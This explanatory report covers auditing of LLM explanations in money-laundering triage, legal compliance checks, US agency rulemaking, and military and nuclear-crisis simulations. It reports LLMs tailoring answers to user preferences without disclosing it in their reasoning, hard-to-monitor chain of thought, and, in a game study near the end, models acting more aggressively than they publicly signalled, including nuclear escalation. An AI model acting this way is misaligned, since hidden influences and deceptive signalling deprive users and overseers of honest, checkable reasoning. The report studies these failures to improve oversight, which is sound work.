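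The unreported shares may be too high. The researchers used only cases in which the LLM took no firm position without the clue, but an answer that takes a side can still match the user's preference by coincidence. Another LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged what the reasoning disclosed. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found more disclosure in every model, but the main pattern held.

Asking for better explanations did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information, the gap in unreported influence between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because unreported influence from user messages increased.

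The researchers also used GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers in eight of the models. Given a tailored and an untailored case, it would score the tailored one higher about 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer raised that figure by one or two points when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest model at the time, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

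### Money-laundering alerts

Banks use software that flags transactions which might involve money laundering, and staff must decide which alerts deserve an investigation. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but the bank has to be able to defend each decision. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a system in which an LLM recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert and gives its reasons. ("AML" stands for anti-money laundering.)

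Real bank data is confidential, so the researchers relied mainly on SynthAML10, an artificial dataset with 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions. Its creators fitted a statistical model to data from the Danish bank Spar Nord and used the model to generate new transactions. A simulator called AMLSim supplied further cases with known laundering patterns. The researchers trained and tuned their system on the earlier alerts and tested it on the latest 20 percent.

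For each alert, the system collects a small bundle of evidence: policy documents, customer details, the rule that triggered the alert, transactions and similar past cases. Each item has an identifier, which the LLM must cite when it uses that item in its rationale. The LLM must also list any missing evidence and any evidence against its conclusion. A checking program verifies that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates in the rationale match them. If a check fails, the program returns the errors to the LLM, which tries again.

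These checks can't show whether the LLM relied on the evidence it cited, so the researchers added two kinds of counterfactual test. In the first, they make a small change to the facts, such as removing a suspicious payment, and check whether the assessment changes. In the second, they remove an item that the rationale cites and run the LLM again. If the rationale still depends on the missing item, they count it as unfaithful.

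| Measure | LLM alone | With evidence retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited items that exist in the bundle | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited evidence contains the facts mentioned | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Alerts for which the system found a small change that alters the assessment | 28% | 41% | 58% |
| Expected response when cited evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
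| Numerical errors | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that the system escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

Retrieval accounted for most of the improvement in the citations, partly because the LLM alone received only the alert and its transactions, with no policy documents to cite. In about one sentence in eight, even the full system cited evidence that did not contain the stated facts.

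The 58 percent in the counterfactual results is the share of alerts in which a change to the facts mattered according to a separate validator, either a set of rules or a small scoring model. It does not measure how often the LLM changed its recommendation. If removing a payment lowers the validator's risk score enough, the alert counts towards the 58 percent even if the LLM would still escalate it.

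The removal test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it runs the LLM again. To pass, the LLM must stop citing the removed item and adjust its rationale or decision in the expected direction. The first requirement is easy to meet because the checking program rejects citations to items outside the bundle. The LLM can meet the second by changing its rationale while keeping the same recommendation. It could therefore pass by dropping the citation and rewording its reasons, even if the evidence had never affected its decision.

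Torres and colleagues also planned to check that decisions stayed the same after irrelevant changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions, but they report no result. Without one, we can't rule out that some decisions changed because the LLM reacts to any edit. They tested a large and a small LLM but do not name them or report their results separately, and the paper refers to a section on the test protocol that is missing. Another bank could adopt the method, but it should not expect the same percentages.

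### When an alert has two sufficient reasons

Removing one piece of evidence can also make an accurate rationale look false. Suppose an LLM escalates 100 alerts and gives the same two reasons each time, that the customer made several cash deposits just below the amount banks must report and that the customer sent money to a high-risk company. An auditor removes the deposits from each file and runs the LLM again, and 55 recommendations change. When the auditor removes both the deposits and the payments to the company, another 30 change and the remaining 15 stay the same.

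If the auditor had stopped after the first test, only 55 rationales would have seemed faithful. But the other 30 may be faithful too, because either reason may have been enough. With the deposits gone, the LLM could still escalate the alert because of the company. Removing only the company would help to separate the possibilities:

| What the recommendation depended on | Remove deposits | Remove company | Remove both |
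|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Deposits alone | Changes | Stays | Changes |
| Company alone | Stays | Changes | Changes |
| Either one | Stays | Stays | Changes |
| Something else | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The 30 alerts belong in the third or fourth row. If removing only the company changes the recommendation, the deposits were not needed and the rationale overstates their role. If the recommendation stays the same, either reason was enough and the rationale is consistent with the tests. The 55 alerts need the same extra test, because the company may have added nothing to some of those decisions.

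The last 15 are suspect because the LLM escalated them without the evidence for either of its stated reasons. It may have relied on something it did not mention, such as the customer's nationality. But the auditor should first check that the evidence is gone. An old case note might still mention the deposits, or the LLM might infer them from the account balance. The LLM may also escalate almost any alert when it has little information. To find an unstated reason, the auditor can change other details in the 15 files one at a time, starting with those the bank cannot lawfully consider.

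Random variation can affect all these counts. If running the unchanged files again alters 6 of the 100 recommendations, some of the 55 changes may have nothing to do with the deposits. The auditor should run each version of a file several times and compare how often the LLM escalates it.

### Stating the reasons before the case

A rationale written for one alert can fit that alert without constraining how the LLM handles the next one. *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an audit in which the LLM gives its reasons in advance as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The researchers then give the LLM individual cases in new prompts without the graph and check whether its predictions are consistent with the graph it stated.

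Suppose an LLM that predicts loan defaults draws a graph with an arrow from postcode to income and another from income to default. In this graph, postcode affects default only through income, so if the auditor changes an applicant's postcode but leaves the income the same, the prediction should not change. If the predicted risk rises from 12 to 19 percent, and repeated runs show that this is not random variation, the prediction is inconsistent with the graph. The auditor also checks whether the LLM was given information from after the outcome. A letter from a debt collector would help to predict a default, but a lender would not have it when deciding on the loan.

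In tests on university admissions and loan defaults, the models' predictions frequently violated the graphs they had stated. Neither random variation, nor inaccurate predictions, nor changes in the graphs between requests fully explained this. Reminding the models of their graphs did not solve the problem. A related ICML paper, *Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, adds that larger models are not necessarily more faithful.

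*Before Normative and Moral Alignment* treats a model's graph as a public commitment. This answers the objection that the graph describes how loan defaults arise in the world, not how the model makes predictions. It is the sensible reading when a bank shows such a graph to a regulator, because the regulator wants to know how the bank will treat applicants. The paper also makes clear that a model can follow a bad graph perfectly. If the graph has an arrow from ethnicity to refusal and the predictions follow it, the explanation is faithful and the regulator can see what is wrong with the decisions.

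### Judges that agree for different reasons

Checking thousands of rationales by hand is expensive, so companies often use another LLM as a judge. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) studied how consistent such judges are. Four LLMs wrote performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees, 320 texts in all. The same four then judged whether each text followed its instructions, such as a word limit or a constructive tone. Each judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature zero.

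The verdicts hardly varied. Averaged over the judges, agreement between runs was between 99.3 and 99.99 percent for each group of instructions. Shergadwala then grouped the justifications by content and measured how often the most common one appeared:

| Instruction | Runs that gave the most common justification |
|---|---|
| Performance review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| Career statement keeps to its word limit | 30% |
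| Career statement sounds action-oriented | 35% |
| Headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
| Review includes at least two project examples | 96% |

A judge might count 185 words in a review in one run and 192 in another, and pass it both times. Both counts are below the limit, so the verdict may be right, but at most one of the justifications can be true. If the review had 203 words, the judge could approve a violation every time and give a different false count in each report. Shergadwala calls this the "Stability Trap" because an auditor who sees only the verdicts would consider the judge reliable.

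Varying justifications are less worrying when a judge is assessing style. A judge that cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next may have found two good examples of action-oriented language. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and newer models may count words more accurately. But a few lines of code can count words exactly, so Shergadwala's advice to leave such checks to ordinary software applies whichever model is the judge.

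He excluded conditional instructions, such as "if the employee is eligible, mention promotion". If a review does not mention promotion, a reader cannot tell from the review alone whether it complies, because it does not show whether the employee was eligible.

### Justifications for each legal criterion

Requiring a separate justification for each legal criterion makes a rationale easier to check. *Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2026) does this for the statements that companies must publish under Australia's Modern Slavery Act. Reviewers must check whether a statement covers each required subject, which is slow because many statements are vague or promotional.

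Experts broke each criterion down into short rules. For remediation, for example, a company that reports a case of modern slavery should describe what it did to put things right. A sentence about reducing future risks does not count. The LLM reads one sentence with its context and the rules for one criterion, then answers yes or no and justifies the answer using those rules. A reviewer can compare the sentence, the rule and the justification without knowing how the LLM works.

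Xu and colleagues trained a small LLM with 3 billion parameters on sentences from a collection of 5,731 company statements. The training rewarded the right format, the right answer and a justification that a second LLM scored highly for following the rules. The model's average F1 score over nine criteria was 63.9 out of 100, higher than the scores of GPT-4o and the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It was slightly worse than GPT-4o at checking whether the company's board had approved the statement, partly because some sentences in the data had lost words such as "approved by". A score of 63.9 still implies many errors, and the researchers want a human reviewer to check each justification and make the final decision.

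They do not claim that the justifications explain how the LLM reached its answers, and the training gives no reason to think they do. The judge rewards visible self-checking and text that is clear, consistent and faithful to the rules. An LLM can learn to write such text however it reached its answer. The same judge scored the finished model's justifications, so a high score is weak evidence of quality.

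An LLM's real reasons for flagging a statement may not matter to a reviewer who checks everything. If the statement lacks a required element, the finding is correct even if the LLM flagged it for another reason. The real reasons do matter when the LLM chooses which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose 50 companies have the same gap in their statements, and the LLM flags only the 20 with foreign owners. All 20 justifications are correct, so checking them would not reveal the bias. The reviewer would also have to look at statements that the LLM passed.

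### Arguments linked to evidence

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a stricter format, adapted from the safety cases that engineers write for aircraft and other critical systems. An LLM drafts an argument as a network of claims, rules, evidence and assumptions. Ordinary software then checks the draft against five requirements, and only an argument that meets all of them enters the official record. If a draft fails, the software reports the problem, and the LLM or a person revises it.

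The table applies the requirements to an invented argument for escalating a money-laundering alert.

| Requirement | Example of a draft that fails | Example of an error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim has evidence or a label marking it as an assumption | "The customer split the deposits", with no source | The same claim, linked to a bank statement that shows one deposit |
| Evidence comes from an approved source | A post on a web forum | A wrong entry in the bank's own register |
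| The argument includes all required steps | Nobody checked the customer's income | Somebody checked it carelessly |
| No two claims directly contradict each other | "New customer" and "customer since 2015" | A contradiction that appears only after adding up the payments |
| The record identifies the model, prompt, retrieved sources and human edits | No model version | A full record of a claim that played no part in the recommendation |

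The software guarantees only that a claim with no linked source can't enter the record unless it is labeled as an assumption and a person approves it. Someone still has to judge whether a source supports the claim, because that depends on meaning. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking a claim to a source does not make the claim correct. He illustrates the design with worked examples but has not tested it in an experiment, so we don't know how often reviewers would catch the errors in the last column.

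An auditor can test whether an LLM relies on a structured argument by editing the argument. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a method for LLMs that write an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, before deciding. A fixed program computes the decision the checklist implies. Even if the LLM's decision matches, the LLM may have reached it directly from the case file and filled in the checklist to suit it. The researchers therefore edit the checklist and see whether the LLM's decision changes to match. For example, changing "deposits below the reporting limit" from yes to no might change the program's result from "escalate" to "dismiss". If the LLM still recommends "escalate", it was not relying on the checklist.

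A bank could avoid this problem by having the LLM fill in only the checklist and letting the program make the decision from it, as in the Aethis tests on written documents. Staff could then check an entry about deposits against the account statement. An entry such as "explanation of income is implausible" would be harder to check, because the customer's nationality could still influence how the LLM fills it in. To test for that influence, the bank would have to run the LLM again with the same explanation and a different nationality.

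## AI in the writing and repeal of regulations

A mistake in a regulation affects everyone the regulation covers. Since 2025, at least two US federal agencies have tried using LLMs to draft regulations or choose which ones to repeal. A court can set aside a regulation if the agency cannot show how it reached its decision, so an agency that uses an LLM has to decide which records of that use to keep.

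### What an agency has to show

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, accepts public comments, and publishes the final rule with its reasons. It must answer significant comments, which are roughly those that could change the rule if they are right. Repealing a rule takes the same steps. If someone sues, the judge usually relies on the administrative record, which is the material the agency considered, and hears no witnesses.

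The Supreme Court set out the duty to explain in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Transportation Department had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, but its road safety agency repealed the requirement in 1981 because carmakers planned to use detachable belts, which the agency doubted would do much good. The court found the repeal arbitrary. The agency had not adequately explained its doubts about the belts, and even if those doubts were justified, it should have considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice, whether it is making or repealing a rule.

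An agency must also give its reasons when it acts. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, relying on principles it believed courts had already established. The Supreme Court disagreed that courts had established them, and refused to uphold the order on other grounds that the commission offered in court. Courts apply the same requirement to regulations, so an agency cannot defend a regulation with reasons it did not give when it acted.

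*Chenery* does not ensure that the original reasons were the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question much earlier and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived, and the decision went back to the department. Courts rarely examine whether an agency's stated reasons are its real ones.

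### The dispute over the amendment of Regulation B

In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B to remove the effects test from the credit discrimination rules. The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and the bureau adopted it unchanged. Some commenters questioned whether AI had drafted the proposal. In the final rule, the CFPB replied "that did not occur" and said its attorneys, economists and other employees had worked on both documents, including the drafting and research.

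The bureau's denial clearly covers the proposal. The bureau wrote only that employees worked on the final rule, which would be true even if they had used an LLM. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that the bureau did not address whether AI helped to write the final rule or analyse the comments, though this omission is not evidence that the bureau used AI.

The commenters had some reason to ask. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a presentation by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending and regulation. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about DOGE and AI* (2025) quotes the report, including DOGE's claim that its AI tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the CFPB. But DOGE was promoting the tool, and the presentation was dated 1 July, four months before the bureau published its proposal. The quoted passage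 also does not mention Regulation B. DOGE's claim and the bureau's denial could therefore both be true.

The lawsuits challenge the process on other grounds. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) objects that the public had only 32 days to comment, including Thanksgiving, and alleges that the bureau left significant comments unanswered or merely wrote that they had not persuaded it. The bureau says that receiving so many detailed comments shows that people had enough time. Orrick (2026), a law firm, lists further allegations, including that the bureau failed to convene a required small-business panel. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced that a second group of plaintiffs had sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. They too allege that the bureau did not adequately address comments,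 according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a claim that AI wrote the rule.

The first group has already found a new argument in the administrative record. The bureau filed a certification and an index of the record on 24 July, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The law requires the bureau to consult certain other regulators before it proposes a rule. National Law Review's *NFHA Amends Challenge to CFPB’s Regulation B Rule* explains that the bureau wrote in the proposal only that it had "offered to consult" them, and in the final rule that it had "consulted or offered to consult" them. The plaintiffs say that the record contains an email listing addresses at several agencies, but nothing to show that a consultation took place. If they are right, the record does not show whether the bureau met the requirement.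 Nor can anyone check the bureau's denial about AI unless it kept a record of the software its staff used.

### A tool that recommended deletions

FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* draws on documents that the advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained. It describes the plan for DOGE's tool, SweetREX, at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it or deleting all or part of it. Attorneys would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. WIRED reported, as quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX*, that the tool runs mainly on Google's Gemini models.

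According to the DOGE presentation, the tool completed decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day. Three employees confirmed to the Post that HUD had used an AI tool to review at least hundreds of lines of regulations. One HUD employee said the tool had misread statutes but gave no error rate, according to extracts from the Post's report in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. A source told FedScoop that the documents do not show whether HUD repealed any rule because of the tool.

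The instructions to reviewers favoured repeal. They called the proposed eliminations "the default case" and asked anyone who disagreed to enter a reason in a spreadsheet. The reviewer guide, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), assigns one row to each section of the regulations and warns that the system captures only edits in the yellow cells. If a reviewer explains a change there, the LLM includes it in the draft.

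If reviewing attorneys give reasons only when they disagree with a deletion, an unchanged row may mean that the attorney read the statute and agreed, or that the attorney never looked at the row. HUD could distinguish these cases by requiring a short reason for every deletion and recording how long the attorney had the row open.

The three possible recommendations also leave out replacing a rule, which was the kind of alternative that mattered in *State Farm*. If someone had used such a tool on the car safety rule in 1981, it could have recommended keeping the rule or deleting all or part of it, but not replacing it with a requirement for airbags only. Under the guide, reviewers make major revisions and replacements in the draft documents instead of the spreadsheet. A careful attorney could still propose a replacement, but nothing in the spreadsheet would prompt it.

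DOGE also proposed using SweetREX to review public comments. The presentation estimated that the tool could review more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, compared with about 36 hours for legal and policy staff. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) puts the tool's time at less than half an hour. The estimate for staff is not credible, because it would allow them only about 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

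### Drafting with Gemini at the Transportation Department

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Gemini. ProPublica based its account on department records and interviews with six employees, and the department did not respond to its questions. More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December, where a presenter entered a topic and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing.

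The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work and that staff would do the rest. One employee took this to mean that their job would be to proofread the output. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel wanted complete drafts within 30 days and was content with "good enough" rules. An employee briefed on the matter said that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

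Proofreading would catch a wrong date or an invented court case, but it might not catch a missing alternative, because a reviewer has to know the subject well enough to notice what the draft leaves out. The department has lost more than 100 attorneys since January 2025, so fewer people are available to check the drafts.

### One comment wrongly classed as a duplicate

Suppose a campaign against a proposed rule provides a 380-word template letter, and an agency receives 6,000 letters based on it. In one of them, a small credit union adds 40 words saying that state law will still require it to test its lending for unequal effects, and that following two sets of rules will cost it $48,000 a year. The agency's software classes a comment as a duplicate if at least 90 percent of its words match a template. In the credit union's letter, 380 of 420 words match, or 90.5 percent, so the software classes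 it as a duplicate and nobody opens it.

The 40 words could matter more than thousands of identical objections, because the agency has to answer each argument regardless of how many people make it. On Regulation B, a critic quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* said the bureau had acknowledged lacking the data to quantify many of the costs and benefits. A lender's own cost figure could help fill such a gap.

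An auditor would need these entries to investigate the error:

| Part of the trace | Entry for the credit union's letter |
|---|---|
| Comment | Its number, sender, time of arrival and full text, with any attachments |
| Classification | Duplicate of template 3; 90.5 percent match; limit 90 percent; software version (and the model, prompt and output if an LLM sorted the comments) |
| Reviewer | Name and time; checked 100 of the 6,000 letters, not including this one |
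| Effect on the rule | No entry for the cost of following state and federal rules; no answer in the final rule |

The reviewer's check can miss rare additions to the template. If 20 of the 6,000 letters contain additions, a random sample of 100 has about a 71 percent chance of including none of them. A better check would use an ordinary program to remove the template from each letter and show the reviewer what remains, in this case the 40 words about costs.

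The effect on the rule is the hardest part to establish, because an auditor cannot tell from the trace whether the official would have changed the rule after reading the letter. The agency needs a list that links each comment to the issues it raises, and each issue to the answer in the final rule, so that an auditor can reclassify the letter and see whether it adds a new issue. If another lender raised the same cost and the agency answered it, the mistake probably did no harm, and courts can overlook harmless errors. If nobody else raised it, the agency may have left a significant comment unanswered, and under *Chenery* its lawyers cannot supply the answer in court.

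The CFPB's final rule usually identifies commenters only by type, such as "one industry commenter". A credit union could check the rule for a response to its argument but could not tell whether anyone had read its letter.

The plaintiffs' own analysis of the comments filtered out about 99 percent of them before classifying the rest. In *The People of America Said No*, Lam, Mugge-Durum and Akinwumi (2026) analysed 64,502 comments for the National Fair Housing Alliance. They set aside 21,755 as duplicates from one template and kept only original letters of at least 250 words, which left 702. Four LLMs then classified these letters by topic and position, and on average found that 93 to 96 percent opposed each of the three main changes.

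The researchers checked a sample by hand but did not report its size, the number of errors, or how they had identified duplicates. Their minimum length would have excluded the credit union's 40 words even if it had sent them as a separate comment. Excluding short comments matters more for an agency looking for points it has to answer than for an estimate of public opinion.

### Whether prompts belong in the record

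One view is that only the official's final reasons matter, because an official who signs a rule adopts its reasons, whoever drafted them. Officials have always signed text written by junior staff. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency's internal deliberative documents are not normally part of the administrative record. This protection lets employees advise their superiors frankly. If an LLM's output counts as an internal draft, the agency can leave it out of the record. On this view, using software to suggest wording does not weaken sound reasons, and a rule with weak reasons will still fail under *State Farm*.

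The case for including prompts and outputs is strongest when the LLM does more than suggest wording. If it sorts the comments, it determines which evidence the official sees. The credit union's argument would be missing from the official's summary, and the final reasons could look sound because of that omission. Secrecy also would not make an LLM's advice more frank. An instruction to treat deletion as the default could help show that an agency had decided before examining the evidence, which a court could not learn from the published reasons. The public learned of that instruction through freedom of information requests. Democracy Forward has also sued HUD over unanswered requests for records about the department's use of AI.

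Keeping every prompt and output would let a challenger find a misread statute or a misclassified comment, but it would not fully explain a recommendation. An LLM's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. The government is also unlikely to know fully how a contractor's model was trained, according to a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

Whether an agency should put an LLM's prompts and output in the record should depend on how it used the output. If the LLM classified comments, summarised evidence or estimated costs, the agency relied on it for facts and should include the prompt and output. If the LLM only reworded a paragraph whose reasoning an official had already settled, the agency could treat the result as a draft. This distinction no longer works when Gemini writes most of the explanation, because the official may first encounter the reasons in the draft.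 The agency should then at least preserve the prompts and drafts, so that a judge can examine them if there is evidence that the stated reasons are contrived.

Federal guidance does not go this far. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2023 that they disclose and explain their use of algorithmic tools when reviewing existing rules, but its recommendations are not binding. ProPublica found that the Trump administration's 2025 orders and plans promoted AI in government but did not explicitly call for using it to write regulations. The Regulation B lawsuits may not produce a ruling on prompts either, since the plaintiffs mainly argue about the meaning of the credit law, the unanswered comments and the missing evidence of consultation.

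## Military and crisis decisions

A federal agency has to publish its regulations and the reasons for them, and a court can set the regulations aside. When a military staff uses AI to recommend a target or advise on a crisis, the record is usually secret, and a mistake can kill people within an hour. US policy nevertheless requires military AI to be auditable.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The "traceable" principle requires it to develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel" understand the technology and how it operates, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The principles cover combat and non-combat functions, so they apply to a program that suggests targets as well as to a weapon. But the "traceable" principle concerns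 the technology and how people build it, and does not expressly require a record of how a system reached each recommendation.

NATO adopted six AI principles in October 2021, including one on "explainability and traceability". It requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or its member states must have ways to verify and validate them, so members may check similar systems differently. The principle names explainability, which the Pentagon's 2020 list does not, but neither document specifies what a log must contain or how long to keep it. The EU's AI Act is more specific about logging but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

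The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets more detailed rules for weapons. It requires appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that this clause was new and followed the 2020 principles, because systems based on deep learning are often hard to explain. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before use. Some weapons are exempt from these approvals, including supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks, but department guidance must require a record of why the exemption applies. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approvals but not the clause on auditing.

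The directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers a weapon that suggests targets to its operator, but probably not a separate planning program that sends a list of targets to a staff. The 2020 principles would still apply to such a program. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update.

The directive appears to still be in force in December 2026. In June, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons (Formosa Deportiva, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report). That period ended by late September, apparently without a published replacement. But the Pentagon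 revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, so it may have changed the weapons policy without announcing that either. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2 December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Since 8 September 2026, a newer rule has required the Pentagon's software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An auditor could learn from these records which model helped to write a targeting program, but not why the program recommended a particular target.

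### One strike recommendation

Suppose an LLM-based planning program recommends striking a warehouse at 03:00. According to its output, an enemy unit stores 40 attack drones there, and the strike would kill an estimated two civilians who guard the building next door. Under the force's rules, a colonel may approve a strike with up to three expected civilian deaths, and a general must approve anything above that. Someone must also have confirmed the target in the past 24 hours. The law of armed conflict also requires proportionality: an attack is forbidden if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

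| Constraint | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The target is not on the no-strike list | Coordinates compared with list version 212 at 02:09; nearest entry is a clinic 340 metres away | Met |
| An officer of sufficient rank approved the strike | Estimate of two deaths; a colonel's approval at 02:31 | Met, if the estimate is sound |
| Someone confirmed the target in the past 24 hours | A photograph of the drones, with no date or time | Undecidable from the record |
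| The expected civilian harm is not excessive | Estimated harm, expected advantage, two alternatives | Needs judgement |

Software can quickly repeat the first check, but the list may be out of date. Version 212 might not include a school that opened last month. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. The US government said that planners had mistaken the building for an arms agency, and that the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address.

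The check on rank is also mechanical, but it depends on the program's estimate of civilian deaths. If a sound estimate would have been five deaths, the colonel had no authority to approve the strike. When a program underestimates civilian harm, its recommendation can therefore go to a lower-ranking officer for review.

The staff could settle the third constraint by finding out when the photograph was taken. Proportionality would still need judgement even with every relevant fact on record, because the law sets no ratio of civilian deaths to drones, and two careful commanders could read the same file and disagree. Replacing the legal test with a ratio, such as one civilian death for every 20 drones, would let the software return "met", but it would be an encoding error. The colonel's limit of three deaths is different because it determines who makes the judgement, not whether the strike is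 lawful.

An auditor can still find faults in how the commander weighed the harm against the advantage. The record may show that the estimate left out the guards, or that the commander knew they would go home at 04:00 and never asked whether the strike could wait. Whether the decision was lawful depends on the information reasonably available at the time, so the auditor needs the file as it stood at 02:31. The death toll, whether ten or zero, does not by itself settle the question.

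The auditor could also rerun the program with 2, 20 and 200 expected civilian deaths. If it recommends the strike every time, the number probably had no influence, whatever the program wrote about proportionality. If it stops recommending the strike at 20, civilian harm affects the recommendation, but the test can't show whether the program stops at the right point.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

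Real military advice is mostly secret, so public evidence about how LLMs behave in a crisis comes mainly from simulations. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five LLMs, including GPT-4. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

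*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

On every turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast. It then predicted the opponent's next move, publicly signaled its intended action and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. It also wrote a private rationale and explained how the action related to its forecast. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over.

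The models chose among 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. He counted an action as matching the signal if their values were within 50 points.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action more aggressive | Action less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
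| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The 50-point rule is lenient for conventional fighting and strict for nuclear actions. Artillery exchanges have a value of 60 and all-out conventional war has a value of 100, so announcing the first and starting the second counts as a match. A nuclear demonstration has a value of 250 and a nuclear threat 350, so a difference of one step counts as a mismatch. Claude matched its signals in 84 percent of its low-level actions but exceeded them in 60 to 70 percent of higher-level ones. Payne interprets this as building trust and then exploiting it, but the uneven spacing of the values may explain part of the difference.

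Accidents further complicate the measure. For nuclear-level actions, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving the action one to three steps up the ladder, and only the affected player learned that this was unintended. On turn 19 of one game, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, worth 725, and an accident raised it to strategic nuclear war, worth 1,000. Payne explains this in the main text, but he also lists the turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, and some of his footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war. A log that records only the final action makes an accident like this look like deception. If Payne calculated the match rates from final actions, they include some accidents too.

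Payne also considers whether the models based their moves on their written reasoning. Two observations support this. The models wrote their assessments and forecasts first, and the software included both in the prompt for the final step. Claude's reasoning also distinguished between threatening strategic strikes and carrying them out, and Claude never carried them out. However, in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but stayed passive. Payne does not report a counterfactual test, such as editing an assessment and repeating the turn, so the question remains open.

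### What a game can show about real advice

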